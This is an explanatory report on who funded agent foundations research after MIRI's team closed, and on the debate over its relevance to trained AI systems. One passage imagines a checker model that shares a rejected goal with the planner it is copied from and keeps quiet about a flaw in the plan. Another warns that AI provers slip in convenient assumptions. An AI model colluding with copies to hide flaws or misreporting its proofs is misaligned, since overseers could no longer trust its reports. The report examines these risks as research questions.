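The researchers on MIRI's agent foundations team lost their jobs when it closed in June 2024, but several of them kept working on the subject. Their funding, and that of researchers who never worked at MIRI, helps show whether funders had given up on the subject or other work had crowded it out.

### Ten works and their backers

The table lists ten of the main works since 2020. An empty cell in the last column doesn't mean that nobody paid.

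| Work | Where the authors worked or studied | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| **Infra-Bayesianism posts (2020)** | Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI | |
| **Garrabrant, finite factored sets (2021)** | MIRI | MIRI |
| **Bell and colleagues (2021)** | Outside MIRI | |
| **Critch and colleagues (2022)** | University of California, Berkeley | |
| **Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023)** | Carnegie Mellon University; MIRI (Demski) | MIRI, for Demski |
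| **Garrabrant and colleagues, factored space models (2024)** | MIRI; universities in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Copenhagen | |
| **Cooper and colleagues (2024)** | Carnegie Mellon University | Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures, Jaan Tallinn's fund, Future of Life Institute |
| **Appel and Kosoy (2025)** | Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL); Technion, Israel | MIRI, Effective Ventures, ARIA, Survival and Flourishing |
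| **Aryal and colleagues (2026)** | 14 universities and colleges; one independent author | Kairos and SPAR |
| **Duclaux and colleagues (2026)** | ETH Zürich, Oxford, Toronto and others | |

Four of the first six works had an author with a position at MIRI, but none of the last four did. The form of publication also changed. Infra-Bayesianism first appeared as forum posts, while Cooper and colleagues wrote for AAAI, a large AI conference with anonymous reviewers, and Aryal and colleagues for a workshop at a 2026 conference on reinforcement learning.

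Researchers with university posts still depended on donors who worry about AI. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer were all at Carnegie Mellon, for example, but in their paper on simulation-based programs they thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, the charitable funder Polaris Ventures, and a fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and is a major donor to AI safety. Oesterheld also had a doctoral fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, and Cooper began the project while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Conitzer's laboratory had a $500,000 grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation for 2021 to 2025 to lay foundations in decision theory and game theory that would help advanced AI systems cooperate.

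These donors evidently thought decision theory had some relevance to AI, but they were paying for something narrower than MIRI's programme. A theory of how programs can avoid mutual defection has a fairly clear use if AI systems start to deal with one another, and a funder could want that theory while doubting the rest of agent foundations.

Research on infra-Bayesianism had more varied funders. Appel and Kosoy credit support for their 2025 paper on regret bounds to MIRI, the Effective Ventures Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research for the British government. So MIRI paid for some of this work without employing its authors.

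MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Its leaders closed the agent foundations team because they thought its research was too slow, and other work took the team's place in the budget. At the end of 2024, after closing the team, MIRI expected its spending to rise from $5.6 million that year to between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025 as it hired more people for communications and technical AI governance.

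Kairos and SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, provided all the funding and logistical support for the first infra-Bayesian program, by Aryal and colleagues. One mentor supervised fourteen co-authors. Such programmes let newcomers try a subject at little cost, but they don't provide the years of steady work that produced the theorems. The Center on Long-Term Risk made a similarly modest investment, paying £9,600 for someone to spend three months summarizing infra-Bayesianism.

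### Researchers without a post

Abram Demski's funding was precarious in 2024, when he had no employer. On August 8, he asked for money on LessWrong. He had applied for grants and looked for jobs without success so far, and had opened a Patreon account to collect monthly payments from supporters. He didn't expect Patreon to become his main income, but he liked the idea of support from many people who thought his work important, because he would not have to keep justifying it in grant applications.

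One reader warned that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level to make a salary. That level was $50 a month at one point, so 200 supporters would have brought in $120,000 a year. Another reader proposed a $10,000-a-month level for anyone who wanted to pay a whole salary, and asked again for a higher level after somebody promptly signed up for $500 a month.

Leaving MIRI let Demski work more openly, and he planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public. He wrote that secret research at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out, partly because it was never clear to him what would happen if the team found something good enough. He also thought secrecy slowed research significantly by cutting it off from outside criticism, though some people at MIRI disagreed.

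Mateusz Bagiński created the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied for money on behalf of several former members of the MIRI team. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose 2025 round distributed Tallinn's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists these amounts for AFFINE and three other recipients whose work is close to agent foundations:

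| Recipient | Main group | "Freedom" group | Average of all evaluators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam Eisenstat's research** | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| **John Wentworth's research** | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| **AFFINE, technical research** | $43,000 | $97,000 | $25,000 | $165,000 |
| **CORAL** | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| **AFFINE, algorithm design** | $0 | $64,000 | $15,000 | $79,000 |

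The first two groups of evaluators judged applications separately, and a third group, concerned with fairness, recommended no money for any of the five. The "average" is a simulated evaluator that gives every real one equal influence. The five grants total $1.235 million, or 3.6% of the $34.33 million the fund recommended. In the same round, MIRI could receive $1.607 million, but $1.392 million of that depended on attracting donations from others.

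Eisenstat's grant is large for one person's research programme, so the fund's evaluators clearly did not dismiss the subject. Half of the grant was to go to MIRI for his programme, although MIRI had refused a year earlier to act as fiscal sponsor for the whole team. Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were among the six evaluators in the main group. The fund did not publish individual recommendations, so it is not known how they judged any of these applications.

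The fund gave no reasons for its decisions and did not say how much each applicant requested. Its method also makes a small grant hard to interpret. Each evaluator estimates how much good every additional dollar would do for each applicant, and the calculation directs money where the next dollar seems most valuable. An applicant may therefore get little because the evaluators think its research is poor, because they think it is good but other applicants are better, or because a small sum would cover most of what it needs.

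AFFINE's share was too small to give the former MIRI team a common home. One of the people who had tried to find them one later complained that they still had none and would probably have to keep applying for money separately. AFFINE turned instead to bringing new people into the field. According to Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, AFFINE's organizers have run one seminar and scheduled another, and they want to start a longer fellowship. They hope eventually to build a hub that supports several research organizations, but are now seeking money to pay their own core team.

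### CORAL's failed request

CORAL consists of Kosoy and Appel. Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request on Manifund, where donors pick projects to support. The request raised nothing and received no comments, so there is no record of why donors didn't fund it.

CORAL had more money than this failure alone suggests. Kosoy reported that the group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, and a lottery in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their grants to Kosoy personally. The $400,000 may include some of the $140,000 from the 2025 round, depending on when she wrote.

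The failed request therefore limited the group's growth but did not end its research. Several funders probably saw merit in the work, since the team of two had five separate sources of money, though none covered the whole cost. The group also faced constraints besides money. Kosoy listed the most likely ways the project could fail, in order, as not finding a suitable researcher, hiring someone who was not skilled enough, and pursuing a research direction that proved largely unsuccessful.

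### Public money for theory

While these researchers relied on small grants, the British government was putting much more money into alignment theory. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen research areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". Grants could be as large as £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

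The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Four new Canadian projects joined the scheme in February 2026, as Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, gave each project $165,000 for one year. The projects draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics.

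So mathematical research on alignment could attract public money on a scale that MIRI's team never had, but the selection criteria favored some kinds of theory over others. UK AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. These criteria are the closest any of these grantmakers came to stating their reasons. Actionability would be hard to demonstrate for work like Demski's, which was still far from producing practical advice, and easier to demonstrate for a bandit theorem or a result about cooperation between AI agents.

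UK AISI closed applications to the scheme and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to make other academic grants.

### A new home for the former MIRI team

In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn, founded a non-profit called Sequent. Clark (2026) covered the launch in his newsletter, *Import AI 461*. Two weeks later, the founders learned that a month-old startup was already called Sequent and renamed their non-profit Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who had been UK AISI's chief scientist, explained the change in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. His colleagues at UK AISI had run the Alignment Project, which had grown to £30 million.

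Resolution wants to find stronger reasons to trust a superintelligent system before anyone trains it. The founders argued that no large organization in AI alignment focused on theory. They also thought one large organization could raise money more easily than several small ones, and they planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They named agent foundations and open-source game theory among their interests.

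Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant is about 130 times the total of the five grants in the 2025 table. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was MIRI's largest donor in 2020. Confirming the grant took six weeks from the first conversation.

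The former MIRI team then found an institutional home at Resolution. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would join him there. They will continue research in the spirit of the MIRI team. Current projects include a theory of concepts that builds on condensation, a theory of trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

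This is the strongest evidence that a lack of jobs had been holding the work back. The researchers joined without having changed their subject to suit the job market, and without having to become more optimistic about how much time was left. Gillen still thinks that agent foundations, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. He generally puts a higher priority on delaying or stopping the race to build it, but sees value in continuing to work on what alignment will require.

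The team also joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its research, though Gillen wasn't sure how much this would help. He had also worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI systems more capable and so leave less time for the research. Automation is central to the organization as a whole. Resolution argued that AI systems had recently become good enough at mathematics and coding to help with alignment theory, and that theory could help people tell real progress from apparent progress. A funder that accepted this argument could have thought the work too slow to fund in 2024 but worth funding in 2026.

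The grant paid for a portfolio of approaches, any of which might fail, so it doesn't show that Coefficient Giving values agent foundations in particular. Neither announcement specifies how much of the $160 million the new team will get. Researchers outside Resolution may also benefit, because it has a small budget for funding other alignment researchers. But Resolution pays well above the usual rates in universities and non-profits, and its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are already scarce. It may therefore make it harder for a group like CORAL to recruit a third member.

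## The dispute over whether the work matters for trained AI systems

The former MIRI team has jobs again, but people still dispute whether its work will make any AI system safer. Some critics think the work is irrelevant to systems like today's language models, while others think it will come too late. More time would address only the second objection, but people often confuse the two.

### Nobody writes a decision theory into a neural network

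A language model's decision theory is a by-product of training rather than something engineers choose. Some critics think agent foundations researchers instead assumed that one could separate an AI system's way of deciding from its picture of the world, that people could understand the deciding part, and that this part would approach an ideal theory as systems improved. In a language model, one network both makes decisions and represents the world. It learns concepts such as "cause" during training and stores them in the same tangled way as everything else, and larger models are harder to interpret. If the critics are right, engineers would have no separate part in which to put a correct decision theory, however long researchers had to find one.

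MIRI replied that it never planned to install a decision theory in an AI system. In *Comment on decision theory*, Rob Bensinger wrote that MIRI studied the subject because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination reveal gaps in our understanding of good reasoning. Similarly, an AI system may contain no explicit rules of probability, but it still has to cope with uncertainty, and its designers will do better if they understand probability theory.

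A commenter, gsastry, suggested that MIRI might be thinking of the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that nobody can build. Success might then look like Carnot's theory, which limits the efficiency of every real engine. An engine that runs between 450 and 300 kelvin can turn at most a third of its heat into work, whatever its design. Agent foundations has few results of that kind for trained systems. Perhaps the closest is Bell and colleagues' proof that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, though it fits simple learners much better than language models.

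A model's decision theory could also matter for supervision. Developers hope to use AI systems to check other AI systems' plans. Suppose the checker and the planner are copies of one model and share a goal that their developers would reject. If the checker reasons evidentially, it may say nothing about a flaw because it treats its own silence as a sign that its copies will keep quiet too. Using a different model as the checker might avoid this problem.

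People who study games between programs, such as Andrew Critch and Caspar Oesterheld, work on agents that can inspect or predict one another, the case where the questions arise most directly. Tests by Kundu and colleagues suggest that this case isn't far-fetched, since several current models switch from defection to cooperation when told that the other player is similar. A sceptic can reply that rivals will hide their code, and that a developer who dislikes a model's disposition can train it to have another. But deciding which disposition would be better is a question for decision theory.

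Leaving that question to the AI system would be risky. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would make sure it took one box whenever a predictor studied it after the change. It would still take both boxes if the predictor had made her forecast before the change, because rewriting itself could not affect that forecast.

### Ideal agents and trained networks

Another objection is that trained models may not be much like agents. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* makes this case about the large, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and argues that thinking can be largely separated from wanting. But the essay also counts Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* among the foundations of a broader study of intelligent systems, so someone can doubt that AI systems will be agents and still see a use for the research.

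John Wentworth's theory of natural latents depends less on what the AI is like. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) explains that he wants to understand abstraction well enough to read a network's concepts reliably, find a good target for alignment among them, and redirect the AI's search towards it. He thinks engineering usually works well where the theory is solid, because without solid theory there are too many designs to test by trial and error.

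Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas. Every collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' speeds, so after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict anything. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence. He hopes to find similar facts about many other physical systems. He also proposes training networks with different designs on real-world data and looking for shared representations.

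One reader doubted that the approach would extend to what people care about, because concepts such as love and humor may depend on having a human mind. An AI with a different design may have no simple version of them to find.

Another reader objected to Wentworth's use of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. In its basic form, the theory describes a Bayesian learner, which in effect tries every possible setting of the network on all the data. Training methods such as gradient descent look only at settings close to the current one. The number of steps such a local search needs grows exponentially with the number of parts that must be in place before a mechanism helps at all. A mechanism with 1,000 parts therefore takes far fewer steps to learn if the network can learn it in pieces of at most 50 parts, each of which helps a little, than if it does nothing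 useful until it is complete. As a result, a network may never find a solution that the Bayesian learner would find.

The reader had not worked this out rigorously or tested it, but it is a good example of how an idealization can leave out something essential about training. The reader still considered the basic theory a useful first step and wanted a more realistic theory to follow.

### Altair and his critics

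The argument about what should count as progress intensified over *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), an essay by Alex Altair, who had then worked in the field for a little over three years. Altair argued that agent foundations is not quite mathematics or science. It studies something in the real world, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and researchers don't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones.

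Altair works on theory rather than experiments because, in his view, powerful agents don't exist yet and building one to study it would be far too dangerous. He thinks current models don't show the behavior he wants to explain, and that he already has enough information and only needs to understand it. He models his approach on the theory of computation. People designed fully general programming languages before any computer could run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed.

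Altair also claimed that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Readers pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed, and Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction weakens the comparison with agent foundations, but it also means that a theory can turn out to be useful even if it was developed without a practical aim.

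The longest reply in the discussion of *Agent foundations* came from an anonymous critic who does not work on AI safety. The critic wrote that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The critic also argued that researchers can already test their ideas on humans and current AI models, and asked why anyone should expect a theory that does not apply to either to fit the first superhuman system. The critic quoted Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's original agenda but expects the first minds people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess".

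The critic also complained that the field's main ideas took shape well before deep learning became dominant, and supposedly apply to any architecture or training data. This is a charge of irrelevance, which decades of further research would not fix. Altair would answer that the generality is deliberate, because he believes that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

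The commenter aysja defended theory by listing ideas that began with pure thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would consist of an irregular crystal. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a low success rate may be acceptable if the successes are valuable enough. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested them and threw out the mistakes.

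Altair answered that he had meant he doesn't run code, not that he ignores reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he intends to apply his theory as soon as he has one, though he would not be surprised if that took a few more years. This is a fair answer to someone who calls the work irrelevant, because no one can test a theory that doesn't exist yet. But it doesn't address the concerns of someone who expects superhuman AI within those few years, and it gives outsiders no way to tell whether the work is progressing slowly or will never produce a theory.

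Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, which studies energies that no experiment can reach. He asked for testable predictions about current or near-future systems, and took their absence as a reason to doubt that the idealized models are relevant. Cole Wyeth offered his earlier prediction that language models would, without special training, be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from a distribution that favors shorter programs, as AIXI's distribution over environments does. Apparently they are, but he said the link to agent foundations was loose and that he was still looking for a better example.

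At least one prominent sceptic, Richard Ngo, has changed his mind. He once argued that people who compare intelligence to physics should compare it to sociology or start-ups instead, where elegant equations tend to rest on unjustified simplifications. He now thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Kosoy's case for theory

Kosoy's main argument, as she told the interviewer Will Petillo, is that someone who measures a trend without understanding its cause can't know when the trend will stop holding. Behavior may change suddenly at some level of capability, or developers may switch to a different kind of algorithm. She compares relying on such trends to looking one step ahead when the cliff is three steps away. Developers can fix the faults they notice, but they may notice the important one too late or not know how to fix it.

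This matters more if people need AI systems to defend against dangerous ones. A defending system would have to plan far better than any human, so it would operate far outside what it learned from human writing. Kosoy sees no good reason to trust that it would stay aligned.

She acknowledges that nobody has a good mathematical theory of deep learning, and describes three ways around this:

- Somebody may develop such a theory, or at least well-supported conjectures, which researchers could combine with her theory of agents.
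- Her theory may lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning.
- Engineers may build systems by analogy with simple algorithms that provably work. Deep Q-learning, for instance, uses a neural network to imitate Q-learning, which has a solid theory.

Of these, the analogy depends least on future mathematics, but it also gives the weakest assurance, since a proof about Q-learning doesn't apply to the neural network. Kosoy thinks theory is the side of alignment research that has fallen behind, but she does not reject experiments and hopes to set up an experimental group to work alongside her. When she spoke to Petillo, her research and MIRI's had very little contact with experiments.

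Demski's latest work, on when people could justifiably trust AI systems, has a related limit. *What comes with cheap math?* describes the approach as covering only "outer alignment", or whether the feedback people give specifies the right goal. Trained networks pose a further problem, which is whether training on that feedback produces a system that pursues the goal.

Sceptics can also point out that no developer is known to have changed how it trains models because of agent foundations. The nearest thing to a counterexample is a proposal from economics, *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which suggests penalizing language models during training when their answers break the axioms of decision theory. Certain theorems show that choices obey a set of axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could explain them. A program can therefore check a model's answers to made-up problems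 for consistency, without people supplying the right answers.

If a model assigns a 70% probability to rain and a 40% probability to no rain, it should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Buying both would mean spending $1.10 to receive a certain $1. One of Andrews's three penalties discourages such probabilities. The other two discourage inconsistent preferences and choices that no expected-utility maximizer would make.

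The idea shows that decision theory can be relevant to trained models even though nobody writes it into them. But Andrews draws on theorems from economics and statistics rather than on MIRI's programme. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still have terrible goals.

### Time, and AI systems that do mathematics

MIRI's shift to policy is the clearest example of short AI timelines leading people away from slow theoretical work. Kosoy told Petillo that she disagreed with MIRI's leaders about how much time was left. She expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, and argued that if governments delayed it, somebody would have to use the extra years to build the foundations. If her forecast is wrong and no delay comes, she could be right that the theory is relevant and still finish it too late.

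By March 2026, the view that theory was too slow seemed common enough that *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question posted on LessWrong, treated it as the current thinking and asked whether AI systems could speed up the theory.

In one documented attempt, Demski used Claude for the proofs in his work with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors. After about two months, he could not say that this was faster than working by hand. He had spent a couple of weeks trying to understand the results himself, and expected to need at least a couple more for a rough draft. He warned that it is now much easier to fool oneself with mathematics, because an AI system will try to prove whatever one asks for and can slip in convenient assumptions. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it cannot check whether those assumptions describe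 the world.

A reader of *What comes with cheap math?* quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks the papers he writes today would take about five times as long without AI because they contain more code, more pictures and deeper literature searches. But he still solves the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper, and writing the kind of paper he wrote in 2020 would not take him much less time now.

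The reply to the LessWrong question was more discouraging. In it, a colleague of David Lorell, who works with Wentworth, said that Lorell tries to hand part of their research to a language model at least once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and sometimes combined a few into a proof, but they were "almost always useless" with anything novel. According to a later update, newer models had greatly sped up the pair's coding, and the two were still testing whether the newest ones were any better at theory.

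Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, makes a similar complaint about AI-generated mathematics in general. He calls the results so far "conceptually stale" and sees them as very laborious constructions that use known methods. He includes a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which are the subject of a $1 million prize problem. Others may judge these results more generously, and the systems are improving quickly.

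If this pattern holds, AI will help some parts of the subject much more than others. Program equilibrium has precise definitions and a list of open problems, and AI agents have already written most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean code. Altair and Wentworth are still looking for the right definitions. Wentworth expects to hand some work to AI if time is short, but thinks human understanding will remain the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

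Proofs now take less effort to produce, which is a reason to think the work may be less late than it looked in 2024. This doesn't answer critics who think the work is about the wrong kind of system.

### What would change people's minds

A theorem that correctly predicted something surprising about a trained model would be evidence that the work matters, as would a developer using one to fix a fault that ordinary testing had missed. Wentworth's proposed comparison of networks could provide evidence either way. If networks with different designs learned the same concepts from the same data, and his theory had predicted which ones, he would have an answer to Showell. If they kept learning different concepts, that would weaken his hopes and Demski's hopes for condensation.

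Kosoy's argument would be weaker if trends measured on less capable models still held after large jumps in capability and changes of algorithm. There would be less reason to study models' decision theories if their choices in Newcomb-like problems continued to depend on wording as much as some do now, and more reason if more capable models chose more consistently.

None of this would show whether there is enough time. A long, enforced halt to AI development would show that, and so would an AI system coming up with a definition researchers in the field adopted. Lorell tries every day to hand his research over to AI, which is a small test of whether AI systems have begun to do such work.
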